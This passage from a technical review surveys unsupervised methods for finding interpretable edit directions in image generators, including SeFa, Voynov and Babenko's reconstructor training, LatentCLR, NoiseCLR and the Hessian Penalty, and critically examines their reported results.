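| Pose | InterFaceGAN | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Pose | SeFa | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Glasses | InterFaceGAN | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Glasses | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

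For pose, SeFa did almost as well as InterFaceGAN, the supervised method. Its gender direction was nearly as strong as InterFaceGAN's, but it changed age more than twice as much as InterFaceGAN's did. Its age direction was weaker than InterFaceGAN's.

Some of this is unavoidable, because eigenvectors of AᵀA with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. In this generator, InterFaceGAN's age direction was far from perpendicular to its gender and glasses directions. If those fitted directions are right, SeFa can find at most one direction from each pair exactly (age and gender, or age and glasses).

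SeFa found no usable direction for glasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large variation and so do not satisfy the objective. However, the objective only measures change in the first layer. Glasses can be obvious in the final image and still depend on a small change in y that later layers amplify. SeFa would then rank the glasses direction low or mix it with others.

The printed scores make the failure harder to interpret. SeFa's glasses row is identical to its gender row, but the text says that age and glasses share a direction. Either the table contains a copying error, or Shen and Zhou used the gender direction as the nearest available substitute. SeFa's smile direction, which the table above leaves out, changed the glasses score by −0.16, more than the supposed glasses direction did. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction was also entangled, changing the gender score more than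 the glasses score.

The failure also does not occur in every generator. With StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou found latent codes that reproduced real photographs, then removed people's glasses by moving the codes along a SeFa direction. Glasses are therefore unlikely to be too small a change for SeFa in general.

SeFa's main advantage over InterFaceGAN is that it can find attributes that nobody has a detector for. In the Progressive GAN, it found directions for hair colour and brightness, and for a range of hairstyles that a yes-or-no label could not describe.

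### Does a large change in the first layer mean anything?

SeFa assumes that a large change in the first layer's output leads to a large change in the image, and that people recognise such a change as a single attribute.

The first assumption can fail even in a simple generator. Suppose the first layer computes y = (3z₁, z₂) and the rest of the network multiplies the second value by 10. A unit step along the first axis changes the image by 3 and one along the second by 10, but SeFa ranks the first axis higher.

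In StyleGAN, the size of the weights is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying the style values for one feature map by 10 and dividing the next convolution's weights for that map by 10 would leave every image unchanged. But the corresponding rows of A would contribute 100 times as much to AᵀA, which could change SeFa's directions. Zhang and Schomaker note that implementations of SeFa usually normalise A first. Scaling every row to length 1 would remove this problem, but it would also remove real differences between rows. The matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal would become the identity, for which SeFa ranks all directions equally.

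Measuring the change in the image itself avoids the first assumption. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) computed the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the whole generator followed by a network that measures perceptual differences between images. Near a given code, a small step along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue produces a large visible change.

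The results give some support to the second assumption. In BigGAN, the top eigenvectors changed the subject's head direction, distance and size, while lower ones changed the background, shading or minor details. In face generators, the top eigenvectors changed head direction, sex or age. In a perceptual study, more than half of the participants saw no change when the code moved along the bottom eigenvectors. But a visible change can combine several attributes, as SeFa's gender direction does.

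Wang and Ponce also tested whether the same directions matter at different codes. They took the eigenvectors at one code, measured their effect at another, and correlated the results with the second code's eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN. For the two StyleGANs, it was between 0.64 and 0.73 in Z and between 0.87 and 0.89 in W. This makes it more plausible that one fixed list of directions can work for all images, and that W suits this approach better than Z.

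The eigenvalues in each generator tested, including StyleGAN2, spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. StyleGAN2's path length regularizer therefore did not come close to equalising the perceptual effect of different directions, although it works on pixel values rather than perceptual differences.

Directions with almost no effect also make angles between other directions hard to interpret. If A is diagonal with entries 3 and 0, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although the cosine between them is only about 0.2. Wang and Ponce suggest the purest version of an edit is the one with the shortest step, here (1, 0). In the first layer, SeFa's leading directions meet this criterion because eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues have no component that A maps to zero.

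In *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) criticise SeFa for ignoring every layer after the first. They observe that SeFa's directions cause perpendicular changes in y, because (Anᵢ) · (Anⱼ) = λⱼ(nᵢ · nⱼ) = 0. They propose a training penalty that encourages the same property in many layers, which makes SeFa a special case restricted to the first layer.

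Their experiments also give a baseline for SeFa by scoring how well one can predict from a pair of images which latent coordinate has changed. On computer-drawn scenes with one object that varied in colour, shape and position, the score was 27.2 for the generator's original coordinates and 58.4 for SeFa's. With two objects and ten factors of variation, it rose only from 25.5 to 30.9. SeFa leaves the generator unchanged, so these gains come entirely from a better choice of axes. Training with the new penalty raised the scores to 76.9 for one object and 48.8 for two, but it requires a new generator.

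In the scenes with one object, SeFa separated horizontal from vertical position but mixed colour with shape. *Self-supervised Enhancement of Latent Discovery in GANs* (2021) found similar mixing in drawings of simple rooms, where SeFa's direction for floor colour also changed the wall colour and the shape of the object. Self-supervised training that started from SeFa's directions reduced this mixing.

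*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021) treated SeFa as the strongest existing method for searching a trained generator, based on two scores that compare the directions with known factors. But plots of the latent space showed that its coordinates did not line up well with the true factors.

### Other closed-form methods

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020) found the same directions in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, published the same year as SeFa. They looked for perpendicular unit vectors that cause the largest change in the layer where the code enters. These are the right singular vectors of A, which are also the eigenvectors of AᵀA. In their test on one version of BigGAN, the calculation took 327 milliseconds and GANSpace took 14 hours. Härkönen and colleagues had reported about an hour and a half for GANSpace on the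 same type of model, which is still far slower than the closed form.

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also claim that their directions are more diverse. They found that GANSpace's directions in BigGAN were not perpendicular and often repeated the same effect. Over the first 50 directions of each method, a step of length 3 changed the image by an average perceptual distance of 0.054 with their method and 0.033 with GANSpace. This distance measures how strong the edits are, not how much they differ from one another.

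The gap is also surprising because the two methods should give the same unit vectors if GANSpace uses the first linear layer and enough samples. A different layer, too few samples or an approximation in the software could explain the gap.

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues went beyond SeFa by finding directions for edits that the user specifies, such as a shift or a zoom. The first layer of BigGAN produces a 4 × 4 grid of features, and moving this grid sideways by one cell should move the picture by about a quarter of its width. Let P be the matrix that shifts the grid. The method looks for a direction q such that A(z + q) + b is as close as possible to P(Az + b), on average over all z. Since z averages to zero, the terms that contain z do not affect the best q, and the problem reduces to minimising

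‖Aq − (P − I)b‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. The direction q therefore changes the average grid b into its shifted version as nearly as A allows. (The full method ignores cells at the edge that the shift leaves empty.) An object detector measured shifts and zooms similar to those of Jahanian and colleagues' trained directions, and the calculation was about 10,000 times faster.

The same singular vectors can help keep an edit from changing other attributes. BigGAN places small dogs almost anywhere in the image but usually centres large ones, so zooming in tends to shift the dog too. Following a circle in latent space keeps the length of the code constant and avoids unlikely codes, but an ordinary great circle also changes the code's position along the other singular vectors. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues chose a smaller circle that changes only the zoom direction and the singular vector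 with the weakest effect. This reduced the average sideways shift to 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other paths, but the zoom was slightly weaker.

Other closed-form and weight-based methods decompose the weights differently or decompose something else. Zhang and Schomaker replaced SeFa's eigenvectors with perpendicular directions found by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components in the weights. On DiverGAN, their method found the same pose direction as SeFa, and human judges preferred its edits of smiles and hair on 100 faces. *PandA* (2022) separates a generator's feature maps into parts, which describe where something is in the image, and appearances, which describe what it looks like. The appearance directions can optionally be found in closed form, as the leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the feature maps. In BigGAN's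 pictures of mountains, the first of these directions controlled the sky. Unlike SeFa, this approach needs generated samples, but it can work at a later layer, where features have positions in the image.

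## Directions trained to be told apart (Voynov and Babenko)

GANSpace and SeFa both look for directions of large variation, which can still mix several attributes. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) instead looked for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They trained a set of directions together with a second network. This network receives the images generated before and after a shift in the latent code, and estimates which direction the code moved in and how far. If it can do this reliably, the directions must have different effects, and Voynov and Babenko hoped that each would then change a single factor of variation.

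The idea came from seeing that, in a generator of handwritten digits, a step along a random direction usually changed several properties at once, and the effects of different directions overlapped. The method needs only the generator's images and gradients, so it does not depend on a particular architecture. It finds one set of directions for all codes, whereas an earlier method by Ramesh and colleagues traces separate curves from each code.

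### One training step

The generator G stays fixed. Training adjusts a matrix A, whose K columns are the directions n₁ to n_K, and a convolutional network R, called the reconstructor. (This A is unrelated to the weight matrix in SeFa.) Both parts minimise the same loss,

E[L_cl(k, k̂) + λL_r(α, α̂)],

where k is the number of the direction, α is the size and sign of the shift, and k̂ and α̂ are R's estimates of them. The classification term L_cl is the cross-entropy −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that R gives to the correct direction. The regression term L_r is the absolute error |α − α̂|, and its weight λ is 0.25.

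One training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a code z from the standard Gaussian, a direction number k from 1 to K, and a shift α from −6 to 6, with all values equally likely. If α is within 0.5 of zero, the program moves it out to 0.5 or −0.5, because very small shifts barely change the image.
2. It generates two images, G(z) and G(z + αnₖ).
3. It stacks them into one input with six colour channels, from which R computes a probability for every direction and an estimate α̂.
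4. It computes the loss.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient through R and the fixed generator to A, and the program adjusts R and A to lower the loss.

Suppose there are 120 directions and the true shift is −3.2. If R gives the correct direction a probability of 0.5 and estimates the shift as −2.4, the loss is 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.89. If R gave every direction the same probability, the classification term alone would be 4.79.

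R and A are trained to lower the same loss, unlike the generator and discriminator of a GAN, which work against each other. R gets better at recognising the directions while A makes them easier to recognise. Voynov and Babenko followed one column of A in the digit generator through training. At first, moving along it changed which digit appeared, but by the end it mainly changed stroke thickness.

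### Two ways to lower the loss without useful directions

If the columns of A can have any length, training tends to make them very long. When a shift c is much longer than a typical code z, the image G(z + c) hardly depends on z. Each direction can then lead to its own fixed image, and R only has to recognise K images.

To prevent this, Voynov and Babenko either divided each column by its length or required the columns to be orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1). For the second option, they used the first K columns of the matrix exponential exp(S), where S is a matrix with Sᵀ = −S. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so training can turn the columns without changing their lengths or the angles between them. In two dimensions, for example, S has rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0), and exp(S) is a rotation by the angle θ.

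The limit on length also keeps the shifts small enough that the images remain fairly realistic. In BigGAN, a shift of 6 along a direction that controls vertical position raised the FID from 10.2 to 14.3, and a shift of 12 raised it to 44.2.

Even a column of length 1 can cause an abrupt collapse, in which a shift turns every image into the same picture. The regression term discourages this, because R cannot predict the size of a shift if the result always looks the same. Without this term, directions that caused collapse appeared.

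### Accuracy and interpretability

Voynov and Babenko tested their method on Spectral Norm GAN, Progressive GAN and BigGAN, but not on StyleGAN. With Spectral Norm GAN, a comparatively small generator, they trained 64 directions for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 128 for anime faces. They trained 200 directions with Progressive GAN for the CelebA-HQ portraits and 120 with BigGAN for ImageNet.

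One of the two main scores Voynov and Babenko report is reconstructor classification accuracy, the share of shifts for which R predicts the correct direction. For comparison, they kept A fixed, either as random directions or as the coordinate axes of the latent space, and trained only R.

Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision rated the directions for interpretability. For each direction, they saw ten random images change as the code moved from −8 to 8. They scored the direction 1 if it had a consistent effect across the images and changed a single factor that was easy to interpret, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores.

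| Score | Directions | MNIST | Anime faces | CelebA-HQ | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | Coordinate axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | Trained | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Interpretability | Coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Interpretability | Trained | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

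The trained directions have the highest accuracy in every comparison, but the loss rewards accuracy, so the interpretability scores are a more independent test. These scores improved greatly on MNIST and clearly on anime faces. On CelebA-HQ, the trained directions scored 0.30 and random ones 0.29. On BigGAN, the trained directions scored 0.69 and the coordinate axes 0.66. Voynov and Babenko give no margins of error, so neither of these small differences is good evidence of an improvement.

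In BigGAN, training produced hardly more interpretable directions than the coordinate axes, but it gave a more even mix of edits. The assessors sorted the interpretable directions into changes of geometry, colour and texture. Geometry accounted for 45 per cent of the trained directions, 17 per cent of the coordinate axes and 84 per cent of the random directions, where all the geometric changes were zooms.

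Voynov and Babenko also proposed an automatic score. It involves shifting generated images by 6 each way along a direction n and training a classifier to separate the two groups. This classifier then labels a set of real images, and a second classifier learns from those labels and is tested on the generated images. The second classifier should succeed if n controls a property that varies among real images. On CelebA-HQ, the average score was 0.66 for trained directions and 0.56 for random ones, but on BigGAN both averaged 0.71. For anime faces, random directions scored 0.81 even though people found practically none of them interpretable. The score is therefore a rough guide at best. Voynov and Babenko used it to sort the directions before looking through them by hand, which took one person about ten minutes for 128 directions.

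### Why distinguishable directions can be hard to interpret

In a generator with two factors, hair length and age, each with its own axis, the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both change both factors. R can distinguish them because hair length and age rise or fall together along the first, while one rises as the other falls along the second. The classification task therefore does not favor the original axes, just as path length regularization does not distinguish between rotations of W.

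The results show that directions R can recognise are not always interpretable. For anime faces, R recognised random directions 85 per cent of the time, but their interpretability score was 0.00. In BigGAN, R recognised the coordinate axes less accurately than random directions, yet people found the axes more than three times as interpretable. Interpretable directions can also be hard to distinguish. If two directions both zoom in, each has an obvious meaning, but R will confuse them.

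Training may still help because R has to recognise a direction from many different starting images, which is easier if the direction has the same effect on all of them. This consistency was one of the two things the assessors looked for. R's task does not require a direction to change only one attribute.

### The number of directions and the regression weight

Voynov and Babenko repeated the training with different numbers of directions. The fourth column gives the number that people found interpretable.

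| Generator | K | Interpretability | Interpretable directions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 32 | 0.58 | 19 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 64 | 0.47 | 30 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 128 | 0.46 | 59 | 0.79 |
| BigGAN | 15 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.99 |
| BigGAN | 30 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.98 |
| BigGAN | 60 | 0.38 | 23 | 0.92 |
| BigGAN | 90 | 0.75 | 68 | 0.90 |
| BigGAN | 120 | 0.69 | 83 | 0.85 |

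Voynov and Babenko explain that a small K makes classification too easy. With 15 directions, R can distinguish them almost perfectly even when their effects are mixed, so training does little to separate the effects further. This explanation fits the BigGAN results, where 60 or fewer trained directions scored well below the coordinate axes. It fits the MNIST results less well, since the score there peaked at 32 directions. A large K also produces duplicates, so the 83 interpretable directions may control fewer than 83 different attributes.

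The weight λ of the regression term also affects how interpretable the directions are. On MNIST, the interpretability score was 0.27 without the regression term, 0.47 at λ = 0.25 and 0.25 at λ = 2. With a high weight, most directions had a similar effect, such as a zoom. The accuracy was 0.88 both without the regression term and at λ = 0.25, so the better of these two settings could not have been chosen from accuracy alone.

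The choice between unit-length and orthonormal columns made less difference. Both gave similar sets of directions, but orthonormal columns gave more varied results for anime faces and BigGAN. BigGAN's latent space has 120 dimensions, and the method learns 120 directions for it, so orthonormal columns form a complete set of axes. Training can then only rotate the axes, and the columns must cover even the parts of the space that have no clear effect.

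### Tests on StyleGAN2

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) later tested the method on StyleGAN2 in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*. They trained StyleGAN2 on four image collections with known factors, such as an object's shape and colour. They found ten directions with each method they compared, then trained an encoder to predict an image's position along them. They scored the result by the mutual information gap, which is high when one coordinate carries much more information about a factor than any other coordinate does.

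The trained directions scored lower than those from GANSpace and SeFa on all four collections. On 3D Shapes, the scores were 0.160 for the trained directions, 0.188 for GANSpace and 0.216 for SeFa. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that ten directions were too few. GANSpace and SeFa can select the top ten from a ranked list, but Voynov and Babenko's method doesn't rank its directions. Training also ran for only 5,000 steps, compared with at least 100,000 in the original experiments. With so few directions and so little training, the test may not show what the method can achieve.

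*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, which proposed a rival method based on a contrastive loss, reported more mixed results. On its version of 3D Shapes, Voynov and Babenko's directions scored 0.168, above GANSpace's 0.121 but well below SeFa's 0.307. The paper also scored edits of FFHQ portraits on how well they changed one attribute while leaving others alone. Voynov and Babenko's method averaged 0.549, ahead of SeFa at 0.534 and GANSpace at 0.517. Its lead over SeFa came entirely from age, where it scored 0.627. Across the other three attributes (smiling, baldness and blonde hair), it averaged 0.523, compared with 0.539 for SeFa and 0.522 for GANSpace.

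The same training can also search for changes to the generator itself. In *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2020) kept the latent code fixed and shifted the weights of one StyleGAN2 layer. A layer has too many weights to train 64 full directions, so they changed only the singular values of its weight matrix. R again predicted the direction and size of each shift. They lowered λ to 0.0025, but their shifts ranged up to 3,500 instead of 6, which makes the errors in the regression term much larger.

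The edits included changes to nose length, the distance between the eyes and the size of a car's wheels. Cherepkov and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce the wheel edit by adding one fixed shift to every latent code, in Z or in W. This is good evidence that no single direction in those spaces controls wheel size, but a shift that depends on the code might still work.

They also counted the effects found in one layer of a horse generator. Among 64 trained directions, they named only three: body thickness, rotation and the distance between the legs. Searching for the weight changes with the largest perceptual effect, as Wang and Ponce had done for latent codes, gave five effects. Training R and the directions within the space of those large changes gave six, including head rotation and belly size. Combining distinguishability with size of effect may therefore work better than using either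 alone, although this comparison covers one layer and relies on manual labels.

WarpedGANSpace, another extension, replaces the straight directions with curved paths. According to *ContraCLIP* (2022), it learns K functions over the latent space, each a sum of paired bumps and dips, and moves the code along the gradient of one of them. The gradient varies across the latent space, so the same edit can use a different direction for each image. A second network again learns to tell the paths apart.

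### Removing the background

The most unexpected direction that Voynov and Babenko found in BigGAN turns the background white and leaves the object almost unchanged. Jahanian and colleagues could not easily have found it with their method, because removing the background from an arbitrary photograph is hard to program.

They used the direction to train a network for saliency detection, the task of marking the main object in a photograph. For each generated image, a program shifts the code along the direction and averages the three colour values at each pixel. It labels a pixel as background if the average is at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as part of the object otherwise. These labels form a mask, so the program can produce any number of images with masks without anyone drawing an outline. It discards masks that cover less than 5 per cent or more than half of the image.

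Voynov and Babenko tested the network on ECSSD, a collection of photographs with complex scenes. To make the generated training images resemble these photographs, they ran a pretrained classifier on ECSSD's training set and generated images only from the quarter of the ImageNet categories it suggested most often. On the test photographs, the network had a mean absolute error of 0.099, where 0 is perfect and 1 means every pixel is wrong. They describe this as competitive with other methods that use only category labels.

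The direction fails when an image has no clear object. For the category "coral reef", it turned the whole image white. The procedure also relied on some supervision, because BigGAN and the classifier had both learned from labelled images, and a person had to find the useful direction among 120.

Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020), in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*, removed these requirements. They trained 120 directions for BigBiGAN, a generator that learned from ImageNet without its category labels, and selected one automatically. For each direction, a program searched for the two colour transformations that best reproduced the shifted image when one or the other was applied to each pixel of the original. To find a direction suited to segmentation, the program dropped the 30 per cent of directions with the largest remaining errors and picked the one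 whose two transformations differed most. The selected direction made some pixels lighter and others darker, which separated objects from their backgrounds.

On ECSSD, the overlap between predicted and true masks (their shared area divided by their combined area) rose from 0.648 with the BigGAN method to 0.684. On two other collections, the overlap also rose, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell slightly. Much of the improvement came from better training data. Voynov and colleagues drew codes close to those of real ImageNet photographs and filtered out poor masks. Without these steps, the overlap on ECSSD was 0.626. The selection needs no labels, but it is designed for one purpose, so it doesn't solve the general problem of deciding which directions are meaningful.

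*Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models* (2021) also extracted object masks from GANs without labels. It reports state-of-the-art results among unsupervised methods on several benchmarks, although its segmentation network was trained only on generated images.

### Directions in chest scans

Labels are especially expensive in medicine, where they may require a radiologist's time. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) applied the method to 246,016 slices from chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. They trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that learns to compress images into codes and reconstruct the images from those codes. Both used 32 latent coordinates.

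They found eight recurring directions: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position in the image, thickness, breast size and position along the length of the body. The last changes which slice of the chest the image shows. Both models were trained only on separate two-dimensional slices, so they must have learned something about how neighbouring slices fit together. These directions appeared in every version of the experiment, but some versions did not separate them all clearly.

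The directions were more entangled when the columns were orthonormal. Using 100 directions instead of 32 made them less entangled but produced more duplicates, as in Voynov and Babenko's experiments. The larger set had to use unit-length columns because a 32-dimensional space can have at most 32 mutually perpendicular directions.

The experiments also give further evidence that R's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the directions are meaningful. Schön and colleagues compared two designs for R: LeNet, a small network, and ResNet, a more powerful one. With 100 directions in the GAN, ResNet's accuracy was 95.2 per cent and LeNet's was 93.1 per cent, yet more of the directions trained with LeNet were easy to interpret. A more powerful R may be able to tell directions apart even when each mixes several effects, in which case training would do less to separate those effects.

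The evidence for what the directions mean is limited. The paper's first author, who has no formal training in reading medical images, named each direction from eight animations and then checked the names on eight still images. A radiologist might have noticed other changes or disagreed with some of the names. Schön and colleagues also found no good way to decide when to stop training or which R to choose, because neither accuracy nor the error in estimating the shift measures interpretability directly.

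## Directions from contrastive and second-derivative training

Voynov and Babenko needed a second network to tell their directions apart. *LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) drops that network and compares the changes each direction causes in the generator's internal features. It looks for directions that have a similar effect on every image but different effects from one another.

### LatentCLR

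The generator G stays fixed while the program trains K directions on small batches of codes. For each code zᵢ and direction nₖ, it computes how the features of one chosen layer change:

fᵢᵏ = G_f(zᵢ + αnₖ) − G_f(zᵢ),

where G_f is the part of the generator up to that layer. It then compares these changes by their cosine similarity, sim, which ignores their size. The loss for one code and one direction is

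−log [ Σ exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼᵏ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼˡ)/τ) ].

The sum in the numerator runs over the other codes j in the batch, with the same direction k. The sum in the denominator runs over all codes j and all other directions l. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Minimising this contrastive loss makes the changes that one direction causes in different images more similar to each other and less similar to the changes that other directions cause.

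For example, with two codes, two directions and τ = 0.5, the loss is −log ½ ≈ 0.69 if all the changes are equally similar. If changes from the same direction have a similarity of 0.9 and changes from different directions have a similarity of 0.1, the numerator is about 6.05, the denominator is about 2.44, and the loss falls to −0.91.

Yüksel and colleagues say that the loss makes the directions' effects orthogonal. With many directions this is nearly right, because the average pairwise cosine among K vectors cannot fall below −1/(K − 1), which is about −0.03 for 32 directions. With only two directions, the lowest loss would come from opposite effects, such as smiling more and smiling less.

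As with Voynov and Babenko's method, however, directions with clearly different effects can still mix attributes.

LatentCLR can also use a direction that depends on the latent code z instead of a fixed vector. The direction can be Mz scaled to length 1, where M is a learned matrix, or the scaled output of a small neural network. In StyleGAN2, the network version found three different kinds of smile.

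Yüksel and colleagues trained 32 directions in BigGAN on a single category, a songbird called the bulbul, in about 20 minutes. The directions also worked in other categories. For example, a direction that made the bird sit on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up. The team also trained 100 directions in StyleGAN2 in about 12 minutes and tested the method on faces, cats, cars, bedrooms, churches and horses.

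The comparison with GANSpace and SeFa used 500 faces per attribute, generated by StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. The table gives the average score from an attribute detector.

| Edit | Before | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More smile | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Less smile | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Older | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Younger | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
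| More lipstick | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Less lipstick | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

LatentCLR did best on age and lipstick in the positive direction, and GANSpace was best at removing smiles. But the methods used different step sizes, which Yüksel and colleagues acknowledge can affect the scores. The test also doesn't measure how much each edit changed other attributes, so it provides little evidence about disentanglement.

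A user study of the 32 BigGAN directions also provides weaker evidence than its reported percentages suggest. Yüksel and colleagues report that participants found 82 per cent of the directions meaningful and saw an obvious change in 80.59 per cent. These figures count every answer except "no", and the paper seems to have swapped them between the two questions. On average, participants answered "yes" to the question about meaning for 14.37 directions, or 45 per cent.

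### The same loss in a diffusion model

Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, adapted the loss to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise ε in a noisy image x, given an encoded prompt. NoiseCLR learns vectors dₖ that take the place of the prompt, and applies the contrastive loss to the differences

Δεₖ = ε(x, dₖ) − ε(x, ∅),

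where ∅ is the empty prompt. To edit an image, the program adds a multiple of Δεₖ to the predicted noise during some of the denoising steps. The vector dₖ is the same for every image, but the change it makes to the prediction is not. Several edits can be combined by adding their differences.

Early denoising steps determine the image's coarse structure, so the timing of an edit matters. Most edits start halfway through denoising, but adding glasses requires a change near the beginning.

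Training needs only about 100 unlabelled images of one kind, such as faces or cats. Learning 100 directions for faces took about seven hours on one GPU. Because one model covers all the subjects, users can apply a face edit and a cat edit to the same image together.

Fifty people rated the edits from 1 to 5. NoiseCLR scored 2.65 for quality and 3.05 for disentanglement, while the best scores among four other diffusion methods were 2.19 and 2.73. Dalva and Yanardag also claim that their edits consistently changed the images least, measured by a perceptual distance. This holds for moustache, gender and race, but not for age, where NoiseCLR scored 0.17 and two competitors scored 0.10 and 0.11.

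Some edits also had large side effects. The "child" direction raised an image classifier's score for "child" by 32.8 points but lowered its score for "Indian" by 37.7. Dalva and Yanardag attribute this to biases in Stable Diffusion. They compared NoiseCLR with GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR only through sample pictures, which is not enough evidence for their claim that it outperforms GAN-based editing.

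### The Hessian Penalty

*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) starts from a different idea of independence, in which the effect of changing one latent coordinate should not depend on the values of the others.

Let G be a single output of the generator, such as one pixel value. The derivative ∂G/∂zᵢ is the effect of a small step in zᵢ. If this effect does not depend on zⱼ, its derivative with respect to zⱼ is zero. That mixed second derivative is the entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries,

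Σ Hᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j.

In the function xy, a step in x changes the output by y times the step, so a positive step raises the output when y = 1 and lowers it when y = −1. The mixed derivative is 1. In x + y, a step in x has the same effect whatever the value of y, so the mixed derivative is 0.

The same functions show why a zero penalty does not guarantee disentanglement. The penalty is zero for x + y, even though both coordinates have the same effect on the output. It is also zero for xy in the rotated coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, where xy becomes (u² − v²)/2. If x and y were the width and height of a rectangle and the output were its area, the penalty would favour axes that mix width with height.

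Computing the whole Hessian during training would be slow, so Peebles and colleagues estimate the penalty with random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Since vᵢ² = 1,

vᵀHv = Σ Hᵢᵢ + Σ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ,

where the last sum runs over i ≠ j. The diagonal part is the same for every v, so only the mixed derivatives make the result vary. Its variance is twice the penalty. For xy, vᵀHv equals 2v₁v₂, which is either 2 or −2. The variance is 4, and the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2.

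The program doesn't need to compute H to find vᵀHv. It approximates it from three outputs of the generator:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε².

For the function xy at the point (1, 1), with v = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the second difference is (1.21 − 2 + 0.81)/0.01 = 2. Peebles and colleagues usually draw two vectors v to estimate the variance of this value. For a network with many outputs, they compute the variance for each output and penalise the largest.

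### Training and searching with the Hessian Penalty

Peebles and colleagues added the penalty to the training loss of a Progressive GAN with 12 latent coordinates. Fine-tuning an existing generator often worked at least as well as training a new one.

One training set mixed 50,000 photographs and 50,000 line drawings of shoes. After fine-tuning, negative values of one coordinate produced drawings, and positive values produced photographs in different styles. The original generator had no coordinate that reliably switched between drawings and photographs.

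With computer-drawn scenes of one object, the fine-tuned generator used separate coordinates for the object's colour, shape and position, and six of the 12 coordinates hardly affected the image. The penalty encourages coordinates to have little effect because a coordinate with no effect has zero mixed derivatives. This is useful when nobody knows how many factors the data contain, but a generator that ignored its code completely would also minimise the penalty.

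The penalty made the Hessians more diagonal. In scenes with one object, the largest entry of a pixel's Hessian lay on the diagonal in 85.7 per cent of cases, compared with 69.3 per cent in a generator given the same amount of extra training without the penalty. But in scenes with two objects, one coordinate changed both objects' colours, although the colours varied independently in the data. Applying the penalty only to early layers could also reduce its value without improving disentanglement.

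The same penalty can find directions in a fixed generator. Peebles and colleagues trained a square matrix with perpendicular columns by applying the penalty to the generator's response to steps along those columns. In BigGAN, they found directions for rotation, zoom and colour in pictures of golden retrievers and churches. In sample pictures, their rotation direction kept dogs aligned better than Voynov and Babenko's did. Strong zooms could still change the background. Some of BigGAN's original coordinates also controlled lighting and background removal better than any learned direction.

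### Perpendicular Jacobian columns

Wei and colleagues penalise first derivatives instead. Their penalty is zero when all the columns ∂G/∂zᵢ of the Jacobian are perpendicular:

Σ (∂G/∂zᵢ · ∂G/∂zⱼ)² over all i ≠ j.

This penalty is summed over several layers. Unlike the Hessian Penalty, it penalizes the function x + y, because the product of its two first derivatives is 1. StyleGAN2's path length regularizer also favours perpendicular Jacobian columns, but it favours columns of equal length as well.

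That difference can determine the axes. If two perpendicular columns have lengths 3 and 1, rotating the latent coordinates by 45 degrees gives columns whose dot product is 4 in absolute value, so Wei and colleagues' penalty increases. If both lengths are 1, the dot product stays at zero and the penalty doesn't change.

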